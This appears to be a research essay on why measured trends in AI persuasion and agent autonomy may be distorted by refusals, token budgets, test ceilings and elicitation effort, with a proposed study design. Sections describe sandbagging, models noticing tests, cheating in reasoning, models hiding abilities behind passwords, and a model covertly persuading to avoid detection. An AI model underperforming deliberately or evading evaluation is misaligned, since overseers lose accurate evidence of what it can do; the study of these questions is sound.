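A ceiling flattens a trend even when testers get the best possible performance from every model. Take a test with equal numbers of one-hour, four-hour and 16-hour tasks, and four models that each have four times the horizon of the one before. Using METR's curve with β set to 1, their average scores would be:

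| True horizon | Average score | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | |
| 16 hours | 79% | 29 points |
| 64 hours | 95% | 17 points |
| 256 hours | 99% | 4 points |

Each model's horizon is two doublings longer than the previous model's, but the last two models score almost the same. Converting the scores into horizons should in principle recover the equal steps, but the best models fail so few tasks that one or two lucky runs can change the result a lot. If a tester reports every horizon above 16 hours as 16, the last three models look identical.

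No scaffold can raise a score above the highest value a test can record, so a test ceiling isn't an elicitation gap. Attitude scales that stop at 100 have the same problem. But testers can create an elicitation gap when they try to avoid a ceiling. METR's note on ways to score agents quotes AISI, which found that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate". The cap keeps scores low enough to compare models, but it also hides what they can do with a larger budget.

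METR has started to use different tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks related to AI research, including a constrained-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a task involving conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger update published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks than the original suite and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff didn't consider any of their designs useful.

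Harder tasks leave room for scores to rise, but they can be too hard to reveal differences between models. Every model scored zero on GDPx's legal tasks, so those tasks can't yet show whether one model is closer to doing legal work than another.

### Do models underperform on purpose?

A model could also do badly on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Published evidence suggests that this has had little effect on recent scores. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes while working towards an answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, though it also found many cases of cheating.

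Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, checked GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging more directly. It gave the model an incentive to answer questions wrongly and measured whether its accuracy fell. OpenAI reports that accuracy did not fall. This is good evidence against one simple form of sandbagging, but the model might respond differently to another incentive or on a long task.

Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Apollo found that in 16% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage safety research, the rates were 3.2% and 9%, depending on the set-up. These tests measure behaviour rather than ability, so the rates may not apply to METR's tasks.

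Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's score, and the model may misunderstand what the test is for. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. The decline from 43% to 16% is also hard to interpret, because the newer model may notice tests less often or may just write about them less. METR similarly worries that if future models show less bad behaviour, it could mean either that they have improved or that they have learned to avoid detection.

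Test awareness could also affect persuasion scores, lowering them for some models and raising them for others. A model told to move a stranger towards an assigned opinion might argue more cautiously if it infers that researchers are watching, or harder if it treats the conversation as harmless research.

Sandbagging would be harder to detect in persuasion. Apollo could compare GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy with and without an incentive because its questions had right answers. A persuasion tester would have to compare average changes in opinion across large groups of people. Even with about 1,900 participants, Costello and colleagues couldn't tell whether the 1.7-point difference between their two versions of GPT-4o was real, so a model that held back by that much could easily go undetected.

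## Which way do unequal gaps tilt the comparison?

Unequal gaps bias a comparison of growth rates only if one gap grows faster than the other. On manipulation tests, several newer models refuse more often than their predecessors did, which makes persuasion's growth look too slow and autonomy's lead look too large. Models rarely refuse to argue about ordinary politics. In that comparison, autonomy's lead may look too small, because small token budgets hold back newer agents more than older ones.

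Nobody seems to have published measurements of both gaps for the same models, so these conclusions combine separate experiments. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) comes closest, separating ability from willingness in fifteen models, but only for persuasion.

### Only a changing gap alters the growth rate

Measured capability is latent capability minus the elicitation gap, or M = L − G. Over a year, the measured score therefore grows by:

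ΔM = ΔL − ΔG

Here Δ means the change over the year. Writing this once for autonomy (a) and once for persuasion (p), then subtracting, gives autonomy's measured lead in growth:

ΔMₐ − ΔMₚ = (ΔLₐ − ΔLₚ) + (ΔGₚ − ΔGₐ)

The first bracket is autonomy's true lead. The second is the error, which equals the growth of the persuasion gap minus the growth of the agent gap.

Suppose both abilities really grow by 10 in a year, in some shared unit. The autonomy gap stays at 20, while the persuasion gap grows from 4 to 7. Measured growth is then 10 for autonomy and 7 for persuasion, so autonomy seems to have grown by 3 more, although both grew equally. The autonomy gap is much larger throughout, but it doesn't affect the result because it stays constant.

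No shared unit exists in practice, since persuasion grows in points and time horizons grow in doublings. The formula gives the direction of the error, but its size has to be worked out for each trend separately, for example as the share of real growth that a test misses:

share missed = ΔG / ΔL

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the growth trend for agents was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Taking the larger budget as the standard, the smaller one missed about 37.5% of the growth (1 − 1/1.6). If refusals hid half of persuasion's growth over the same period, persuasion's trend would be the more distorted of the two. We still wouldn't know which ability was growing faster, because these shares only measure how far each trend is from its own true value.

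The answer also depends on whether the budget is fixed in tokens or in money. AISI points out that larger token budgets become affordable as the cost per token falls. If latent capability means what a model can do for $100, then a test with a fixed token limit understates that capability more each time prices drop, even if the model hasn't changed.

### A constant gap still delays the warning

A gap that never changes leaves the growth rate correct but makes every measured score too low, so a test registers each level of ability late. If an ability grows in a straight line, the delay is:

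delay = G / growth of the measured score per year

G is the gap between the ability and the measured score when the ability reaches the threshold. If the gap stays at G, the score rises as fast as the ability. If the gap grows, the score rises more slowly and reaches the threshold later. If the gap grows as fast as the ability, the score never reaches the threshold.

Two illustrations show how much the slope matters. The inputs are plausible figures, and neither gap is a measured one.

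Suppose an autonomy test measures an agent's time horizon at half its true length, and time horizons double every four months. The measured horizon is then one doubling, or four months, behind the true one.

Suppose a test understates a model's persuasive effect by 3.5 points, the difference Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o. Across all their models, the effect grew by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Assuming compute grows fivefold a year, the effect would grow by 1.59 × log₁₀(5), or about 1.1 points a year. The test would then show a given level of persuasion about three years after models reached it.

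If both abilities crossed their thresholds on 1 January 2027, the agent test would detect the crossing in May 2027 and the persuasion test in early 2030. Anyone relying on the tests would conclude that AI had crossed the autonomy threshold almost three years before the persuasion threshold.

The persuasion test's gap would have to be below 0.4 points for the test to be only four months late. That is less than the 0.43 points that personalisation added in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The agent test would have to understate time horizons about 700-fold to be as late as the persuasion test.

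The three-year figure is fragile, though, because nobody knows how fast persuasion is growing:

| Assumed source of growth in persuasion | Points a year | Delay from a 3.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, at the rate for all models | 1.1 | 3.1 years |
| Compute, at the rate for open models with identical post-training | 1.3 | 2.7 years |
| Compute, at the rate for developers' own models | 0.2 | About 16 years |
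| Updates like GPT-4o's between August 2024 and March 2025 | 5.5 | Just under 8 months |

The first three rows assume fivefold growth in compute. Given the uncertainty in the 1.59-point estimate alone, the first delay could be from about 2.4 to 4.7 years. The 16-year figure comes from an estimate that could easily be zero, in which case the delay would have no limit.

The last row is closer to how companies work, since OpenAI made that improvement with no known increase in training compute. If developers keep making changes like that, a persuasion test would catch up much sooner than the compute trend implies. But one pair of releases is weak evidence for a yearly rate, and later updates could just as easily make a model less persuasive.

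The delay also matters only for thresholds that AI systems haven't yet been shown to cross. They have already beaten champion debaters in typed conversations, so an elicitation gap can no longer delay that discovery. It could still delay the discovery of a greater ability, such as changing most people's minds on issues they care about. If people can't be persuaded past a certain point, as some psychological theories hold, latent ability may level off just above such a threshold while measured ability levels off just below it.

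### A few refusals can cancel a year of progress

Slow growth also makes persuasion scores sensitive to small changes in the attempt rate. For example, a model might have a persuasive effect of 10 points when it tries, and its successor a year later might have an effect of 11.1. If the first always tries, but the second tries in only 90% of conversations and leaves opinions unchanged in the rest, both average about 10 points, so the scores show none of the year's progress.

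Even fewer refusals can make the trend look flat if the newer model argues for the opposite side when it refuses to argue for the assigned one, as GPT-5.2 usually did with conspiracy theories. If the model is equally persuasive in both directions, an attempt rate of 95% is enough to do this.

Refusing one task in ten hides much less progress in autonomy. METR's 50% horizons are roughly four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so success falls gently as tasks get longer. On a curve with that slope, the refusals shorten the 50% horizon by a little under a quarter, or about a month and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. (The 14% loss in the earlier example assumed a steeper curve.) So the same rise in refusals could hide a year of growth in persuasion but only about a month and a half in autonomy, if persuasion is growing at about 1.1 points a year. At 5.5 points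 a year, the refusals would hide about two months of persuasion growth.

### Average model or best model?

The choice of summary statistic can create or remove a trend by itself. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues are a clear example. When the researchers told GPT-4o to promote a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on average. They later gave four newer models the same task, and the result depends on how one combines them:

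| Summary of the newer models | Change in belief | Difference from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all four | +11.6 | −0.3 |
| Median of all four | +18.5 | +6.6 |
| Mean without GPT-5.2 | +20.1 | +8.2 |
| Best model, Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +11.3 |
| OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −25.9 |

The mean suggests that persuasion hasn't improved at all since GPT-4o. The best model's effect is almost twice as large.

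Different prompts can't explain the increase, because Costello and colleagues gave the newer models the same prompts they had used with GPT-4o, including the permission to invent evidence. But the newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as GPT-4o, and the typical conversation lasted 9.6 minutes instead of 5.7. The participants were also younger, averaging 46 to 48 years old rather than 59, though the researchers found no reliable link between age and how far people's beliefs moved. The GPT-4o figure is adjusted for people's starting beliefs, while the main analysis of the newer models isn't. Google also upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through the study.

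Of these, length seems most likely to matter. But the newer models wrote more without being told to, so their extra length is arguably part of what makes them more persuasive.

Picking the best of four results also favours whichever model got lucky. But luck is unlikely to explain an 11-point increase, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 19.9 and the one for GPT-4o ends at 13.4. A fairer comparison would be between the best models of 2024 and 2026, but Costello and colleagues tested only GPT-4o from 2024.

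The conversations in which models argued against a conspiracy provide a check, because GPT-4o almost never declined that task. GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 17.1, Grok 4 by 18.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by 25.3. The three newer models averaged 20.3 points, 7.4 more than GPT-4o. Their gain over GPT-4o was similar, at 8.2 points, when they promoted conspiracies. Persuasive ability therefore seems to have grown in both directions, and the mean for promoting conspiracies stayed flat because GPT-5.2 refused to do it.

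Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 18 months after that version of GPT-4o, so the best score rose by roughly 7.5 points a year. Undecided people's beliefs about conspiracies may be easier to change than political opinions. But if political persuasion grew at even half that pace, a 3.5-point gap would delay detection by about a year rather than three.

Trends in autonomy are usually estimated from the best models. AISI, for example, uses only frontier models to estimate its doubling times. Comparing such a trend with the average persuasion score of all the models in a study exaggerates autonomy's lead, even if every score is accurate.

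### The case that persuasion is understated more

The argument for this direction of bias holds only if more capable models refuse more than less capable ones, so that the persuasion gap grows with ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues found this pattern on one of their tests.

The researchers adapted nine published tests of persuasion to a single set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, from a small Llama model with three billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Another language model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, played the person being persuaded, and no people took part. The researchers scored a refusal as zero.

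In the False Claim test, a model gets a factual question and a wrong answer, and must write a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer. GPT-4.1-mini then reads the paragraph and answers the question. Each tested model wrote 1,320 paragraphs, covering 120 questions and eleven persuasion strategies.

Models declined, either by refusing outright or by correcting the false claim, in anywhere from 12% of paragraphs (LG's EXAONE) to 84% (Claude Fable 5.1). GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright but corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. More capable models declined more often, so they tended to score lower on the test. The rank correlation between general capability and declining was 0.76, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

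The order changed when the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's paragraphs then succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Differences in how often models decline to support the claim can therefore reverse a ranking. As a rough estimate, if GPT-5.6 Sol supported the claim in 36% of its paragraphs and the ones correcting it never misled the reader, its overall score would be about 33% (0.36 × 91%). A model with the median success rate that declined only 12% of the time would score about 55%.

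GPT-5.6 Sol may have complied mainly with requests to argue for the more plausible false claims, which would inflate the 91%. Dementaviciute and colleagues still conclude that a low score on manipulation may reflect stronger safeguards rather than weaker ability.

A test that worked for older models can also stop working for newer ones. OpenAI treated MakeMeSay, a game in which the model tries to get another player to say a codeword, as a task that models don't refuse, but Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game. It ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of non-manipulative persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests that gave reliable results.

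The same shift appears between model generations. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) ran their earlier test of attempt rates on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade someone to commit plainly harmful acts, whereas GPT-4o had tried on 59 of 100 such topics. Both newer models also refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements that undermine human control of AI, where the refusal rate had previously been close to zero.

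Companies that sell coding agents have commercial reasons to keep improving scaffolds, but no comparable reason to bring out a model's skill at manipulation. If the gap between tested and actual ability shrinks for autonomy and grows for persuasion, both changes make autonomy's lead over persuasion look too large.

### Where that case weakens

Refusals don't rise steadily at every company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade on 35% of the plainly harmful topics. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, complied with almost every request, so the gap due to refusals on those topics shrank. But among Google's smaller Flash models, Gemini 3 Flash complied much less often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had complied almost every time.

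Changing a model's reasoning setting can affect the results as much as switching to a new model. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on about 90% of the harmful topics with little reasoning and about 25% with extensive reasoning, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings. A tester who changed the reasoning setting between model generations could easily mistake its effect for a difference between the models.

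Claude's results also vary between experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracies and loss of human control, but Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote a conspiracy in 97% of its conversations in Costello and colleagues' experiment. The participants in that experiment were real, undecided people, while the earlier test used a simulated user who initially disbelieved the claim. The higher rate may reflect that difference rather than weaker safeguards in the newer model.

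#### The best persuader may not refuse

Refusals make a trend based on the best model understate the frontier only if a model that refuses would otherwise beat the best one that complies. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 would have had to raise belief by more than 23.2 points to change the top score. That's possible, but matching the average for the models that complied, about 20 points, wouldn't have been enough.

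However, the best persuader is hard to identify. Seven different models came first across Dementaviciute and colleagues' nine tests. The eight reliable tests produced rankings of the five most advanced models that were, on average, unrelated. A tester who tracks the best score on one task may therefore be following a model that isn't the best at another.

#### Models rarely refuse ordinary persuasion

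Fifteen models each took nine tests, making 135 combinations. Most combinations had no refusals. Models refused more than a quarter of the time in only seven, six of which involved Claude Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. On the five tests of ordinary persuasion, more capable models tended to score higher, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.90.

The models in Chen and colleagues' political experiments almost never declined either. If attempt rates stay close to 100% on topics like these, refusals don't make the persuasion gap grow. Testers' prompts could still suit newer models less well, as happened with the information prompt and GPT-5, but that could bias the trend either way.

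#### Agent gaps can grow too

AISI's smaller token budget missed 37.5% of growth, which gives a sense of how large the opposing error can be. In the earlier example of a model that starts at 10 points and improves by 1.1 a year, refusals would hide the same share of persuasion's growth if the attempt rate fell by about four percentage points a year. Some companies' models have changed by more than that on manipulation tests, but no study has found a decline of that size on ordinary politics.

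McFadyen and colleagues show that newer agents lose more from a small token budget because they improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens on each. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later ones generally kept improving. On the command-line test TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the 10-million-token limit.

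But the agent gap can also shrink. Letting agents submit more answers after their first one raised success rates by 6 to 17 percentage points on every main test. On Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, newer models tended to gain less from this, probably because they solved more tasks on the first try. A test that allowed only one answer would therefore understate older models' abilities more than newer models' and make progress look too fast. McFadyen and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive because each test included only six models.

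Withholding tokens usually hurts newer agents most, but withholding retries sometimes hurts older ones most, so "the agent gap" does not consistently grow or shrink as agents get newer.

### How the cases compare

The table lists the main combinations. Each row describes what happens between an older generation of models and a newer one, and the last column shows the result of the error formula.

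| What changes between generations | Persuasion gap | Agent gap | Autonomy's lead in growth looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither refusals nor the quality of agent tests | Constant | Constant | Correct |
| Newer models refuse more persuasion | Grows | Constant | Too large |
| Newer models refuse more, and only newer agents get better scaffolds | Grows | Shrinks | Too large, for two reasons |
| Models comply, but agent tests keep a small token budget | Constant | Grows | Too small |
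| Newer models refuse less, as Gemini 3 Pro did | Shrinks | Constant | Too small |
| Models comply, and agents get one try on tasks where retries help older models more | Constant | Shrinks | Too large |
| Newer models refuse more, and agent tests keep a small token budget | Grows | Grows | Too large or too small, depending on which gap grows faster |

For manipulation tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent public models, the evidence best fits the rows in which refusals increase. For political persuasion compared with AISI's cybersecurity tasks at 2.5 million tokens, it best fits the row with compliant models and a small token budget.

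The gap is harder to judge for METR's software tasks. METR gave most of its early models enough tokens for success rates to level off, which suggests a roughly constant gap, but its extra work on o1 may have shrunk the gap for that model. Comparing political persuasion with METR's series could therefore be nearly unbiased or somewhat overstate autonomy's lead.

The last column covers growth rates only. A constant gap in the first row would still delay the persuasion test more than the agent test if persuasion grows slowly. A tester could measure both growth rates correctly and still be wrong about which ability arrives first.

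### Products, misusers and models with their own aims

Whether a refusal counts as an error at all depends on the danger someone wants to forecast.

A measure of how a released product affects its ordinary users should include refusals. If people ask GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory and it talks them out of it, the −14.0 result describes what the product does. Scoring refusals as zero, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did in their main results, also describes a model as its developer released it. Similarly, an agent's score at the budget customers normally pay for is the right one for forecasting what they will get. The unequal gaps matter little for these purposes if the tests use realistic requests and budgets.

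Someone determined to misuse AI can choose among models. If GPT-5.2 won't promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 probably will, and someone with technical skill can fine-tune an open model. One company's refusals therefore do little to limit the persuasive capability such a person could obtain, and the performance of the best model that complies is a reasonable lower bound on that capability.

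How far a misuser could exceed that bound depends on effort. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that, for misuse by people, judging whether testers have tried hard enough means comparing their labour and skills with the misuser's. An expert team may well get more out of a model than a lone criminal. It's less clear that a few academic teams can outdo a government or a large advertising business that runs persuasion experiments on millions of people.

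Money matters in the same way for agents. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets are more informative about everyone else. A small-budget score may be about right for a poor misuser, but for a rich one with access to compliant models, the small token budget may be the larger source of error and make autonomy's growth look slower than it is.

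The whole refusal gap matters if a model pursues its own aims. Safety training doesn't necessarily remove the ability to persuade, and a model might use that ability for its own purposes even if it would refuse to use it for someone else's. This holds even if another company's model is more persuasive, because the question is how persuasive this particular model could be.

Tests that instruct a model to persuade people provide little evidence about whether it would do so unprompted. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that telling a model to argue against human control differs from the situations that worry researchers most, such as a model slowly building a user's trust to avoid detection. Their attempt rate measures obedience to an explicit request, so a model could have a low rate and still try to persuade people unprompted.

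Redwood Research describes measuring the underlying ability either by prompting a helpful-only version of the model, with a scaffold if needed, or by fine-tuning the model for the specific ability. Without tests like these, outsiders know least about the persuasive ability of the models that refuse most strongly. If those are also the most capable models, as the False Claim results suggest, public scores will understate persuasion most where this threat is greatest.

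## How could the two trends be measured on equal terms?

A fair comparison would test models from several years on both persuasion and long tasks, first with a basic set-up and then after a serious attempt to get each model's best performance. Nobody seems to have run such a study. Existing persuasion experiments are about large enough to detect a 3-point change in the persuasion gap, but detecting a 1-point change would require far more participants.

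### The design

The study should cover at least three generations of models from each of two companies, since any two releases can give a misleading trend. A series of open models with identical post-training would also help. Testers would give every model the same persuasion test and the same long tasks in three conditions.

In the basic condition, the public version of the model gets a plain instruction to persuade someone in a typed chat. For the long tasks, it gets a simple scaffold and a fixed token budget. Most published tests look roughly like this. In the next condition, the helpful-only version gets the same set-up, so the difference in results mostly reflects safety training. In the strong condition, the helpful-only version gets the best tools and settings testers can find. For persuasion, that could mean a choice of prompts, web search and a reward model that picks the most persuasive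 reply. For long tasks, it means a choice of scaffolds and many more tokens.

With invented numbers, one company's results might look like this:

| Model and test | Public, basic | Helpful-only, basic | Helpful-only, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, persuasion | 8 points | 9 points | 12 points |
| Newer model, persuasion | 8 points | 12 points | 15 points |
| Older model, time horizon | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
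| Newer model, time horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |

In the public models' basic scores, persuasion didn't improve while the time horizon doubled twice. In the strong condition, persuasion grew by 3 points and the time horizon doubled three times. The basic tests therefore missed all of the growth in persuasion but only a third of the growth in autonomy.

The middle column shows part of the reason. The persuasion gap grew from 4 points to 7, entirely because safety training lowered the older model's result by 1 point and the newer model's by 4. Poor equipment lowered each model's result by 3 points. The agent gap grew from one doubling to two, entirely because the newer model gained more from better equipment.

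Testers should also record how often the model tries to persuade in each persuasion condition. If a "helpful-only" model declines in one conversation out of five, it isn't helpful-only on those topics. If the public version tries every time but scores lower than the helpful-only model, safety training has probably weakened its arguments. For long tasks, testers should count the runs in which a model refuses, gives up early or cheats.

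Testers should evaluate older models the same way as newer ones, including with new scaffolds at matched budgets. They should choose the best prompt and scaffold for each model separately, then score the model on new participants and tasks. Reusing the ones from the selection stage would inflate the score, because the best of, say, twenty prompts will have come out ahead partly by luck.

All the persuasion tests should run in the same weeks, with participants randomly assigned to models. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent AI users were harder. If people use AI more every year, participants in a 2024 test may have been easier to persuade than participants in a 2026 test.

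Researchers who add newer models could retest one of the open models as a fixed reference. Human persuaders would work less well for this, because the AI systems already score above the human range. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the highest of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 4.0 points below the AI average.

### How many people would it take?

The standard formula for comparing two groups is:

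n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and δ is the smallest difference testers want to detect. The spread σ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after adjusting for their initial ones. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

If people's initial and final ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the initial ratings removes about half the variance in the final ratings, which roughly halves the number of people needed.

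If σ is 20 points, which is a round guess, a study would need about 6,300 people per group to detect a 1-point difference. It would need about 2,500 per group to detect a difference of 1.59 points, the growth that Hackenburg and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in training compute.

The conspiracy experiments allow a better estimate of σ. In Study 1, Costello and colleagues compared how far GPT-4o moved people when it argued for and against a conspiracy theory. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.95 to 4.01, which implies a standard error of about 1.27 points. If the 1,092 participants were split about evenly, σ was about 21 points. σ was probably smaller, about 17 points, among people who heard only the case for the theory. It could also be different for political issues.

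With σ at 21, the numbers are:

| Smallest difference to detect | People per group, comparing two models | People per group, comparing two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 1.59 points | 2,700 | 5,500 |
| 3 points | 770 | 1,540 |

The last column is twice the one before it because measuring a change in the gap requires four groups (the older and newer models, each in the basic and strong conditions), and every group adds its own random error.

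Six models in three conditions make 18 groups. To detect a 3-point change in a gap, the study would need about 27,700 conversations. Participants in the first three studies of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had about four conversations each. At that rate, roughly 6,900 people might be enough if earlier conversations don't affect later ones, which is almost exactly how many took part in that whole project. Detecting a 1-point change would take about 249,000 conversations.

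A feasible study could therefore detect a large shift in refusals but miss a slow drift. Comparing the oldest models with the newest would help, because a drift would have had more time to build up. Testers would need a control group to report each model's persuasive effect, but not to measure the gaps between conditions, because the control average cancels out in the subtraction.

Once people have timed the long tasks, testers can run them without participants. Testers can also use the same tasks in every condition, so that differences in difficulty between tasks affect all conditions alike. But they need enough long tasks for the strongest agent to fail a good share of them.

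### Did the elicitation work?

Researchers can test elicitation by deliberately hiding an ability in a model and checking whether elicitation recovers it. This is stricter than checking that a score has stopped rising, because scores can level off even when elicitation has failed.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues built two kinds of models designed to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They trained "password-locked" models to answer correctly with the password and badly without it. They made "circuit-broken" models with a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing.

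Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, later tried several recovery methods on models of both kinds, without using the password. They used a base model from the company Mistral and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly:

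| Recovery method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the model's weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

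The researchers developed the last method themselves. They sort a model's attention heads, which pass information between words, into groups whose activity tends to vary together. They then find the heads that lose the most connections within their group when the model underperforms, and retrain only those.

No method worked best on every model. Fine-tuning the whole model recovered much of the ability in one circuit-broken model but did badly on both password-locked ones, where simple prompting worked much better. On the circuit-broken instruct model, prompting did little better than random guessing among four options. A team using only one method could have missed most of a hidden ability.

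The best method also varied by model when Niyigaba and colleagues told ordinary models to underperform. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by about 46 percentage points but lowered Mistral-24B's by about 9. So the strong condition should include several methods for each model, with the best result reported.

These experiments are an imperfect stand-in for safety training. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish sandbagging from safety refusals. Models usually refuse openly, which makes refusals easier to find and probably easier to fix. For example, when Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, it almost stopped refusing harmful persuasion requests. But a model that has stopped refusing may still argue below its best.

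The worked examples and fine-tuning used to recover the ability also relied on questions with right answers, which persuasion testers wouldn't have. The researchers who hid the ability also knew it was there. Recovering a known ability is good evidence that a method can work, but it can't prove that the method would find everything GPT-5.2 can do.

Testers could still adapt the idea to persuasion. They could train an open model to argue weakly unless it sees a password, then give it to a team that doesn't have the password. If the model's persuasive effect is 10 points with the password and 4 without, a team that reaches 8.8 has recovered 80% of the hidden ability. Testers would need about 4,800 people per group to tell an effect of 8.8 points from one of 10.

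### When does an elicited score bound the risk?

An elicited score can serve as an upper limit on danger only under certain assumptions. For misuse by people, the testers must be at least as skilled and well funded as the misusers, and the test must resemble the harm in question. The available methods must also stay the same. Scaffolds and prompts usually keep improving after release, so a developer would need to repeat the test periodically. Retesting works for a model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can restrict or withdraw, but not for an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

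If a model might hold back on purpose, testers need either good evidence that it isn't or a training process that would stop it. Such training works only if the model also holds back during training, gets a lower reward for it, and changes its behaviour as a result.

The training reward is noisier for persuasion than for software tasks, where a failed test shows immediately that the code is wrong. The outcome of a single conversation varies by about 20 points from person to person, so a model that holds back by 2 points would barely lower its reward in any one conversation. Training would need a huge number of conversations to correct this.

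Having a model imitate human experts wouldn't solve this either, because AI systems already out-persuade them. A model could copy the experts perfectly and still hide some of its ability. So an elicited score is probably a more reliable upper limit for autonomy than for persuasion, and even the strong condition may still understate persuasion more than autonomy.

### Access to old and helpful-only models

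Outsiders can't retest a closed model after its developer withdraws it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but open models may not represent the leading companies' best systems. For closed models, a developer that has kept its old models would have to run the tests itself or give outsiders access. The study would work best if companies agreed to do this before retiring a model.

Access to helpful-only versions also depends on the developers. If a company refuses, researchers can sometimes fine-tune a public model to remove its refusals, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o. The fine-tuning might damage the model in other ways, so researchers should compare the altered and public versions on harmless topics. If the altered version is worse at arguing that cake is better than pie, the fine-tuning has probably damaged it.

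### What counts as equal effort?

An engineer gets much more feedback from a week of work on agents than from a week on persuasion, so spending the same number of engineer-weeks on each ability would not put them on equal terms. An engineer can try a new agent scaffold on practice tasks and see the scores without recruiting anyone. Comparing two persuasion prompts to within 1 point takes about 13,800 conversations. At nine minutes each, the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, that is about 2,100 hours of participants' time.

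A budget in money would have the same problem. Testers could instead keep working on each ability until further work stops helping, but they'd need very large samples to detect small gains in persuasion. A plateau might also be hard to interpret. Elite debaters spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool and improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The small gain might reflect a limit on how far people can be persuaded, or just poor coaching.

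No definition of equal effort seems neutral. For both persuasion and autonomy, testers should probably publish the scores they reached after several amounts of work, such as one, four and twelve engineer-weeks, along with what they spent on participants and computing. Readers could then see whether the comparison depends on when the testers stopped.

### Protecting participants

Hackenburg and colleagues had approval from ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and from a research board at the UK AI Security Institute. They told participants in the consent form that they might talk to an AI model, and debriefed everyone afterwards. A study of ordinary political issues could follow the same procedure.

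Researchers who deliberately mislead people must also tell them so afterward and correct the false claims, as Costello and colleagues did. In Study 1, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 19.2 points after this correction and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

Those results are encouraging, but they were measured immediately after the correction, and the harm may go beyond the belief discussed. In Study 1, the case for one conspiracy theory also increased people's trust in AI and their belief in theories the conversation hadn't covered. A new study should also measure these effects after the debrief, and contact participants again weeks later.

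Another problem with the strong condition is that it involves building a better tool for manipulation. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of successful conversations would help anyone running a propaganda campaign. The researchers could publish their scores but keep that model and the best prompts private.

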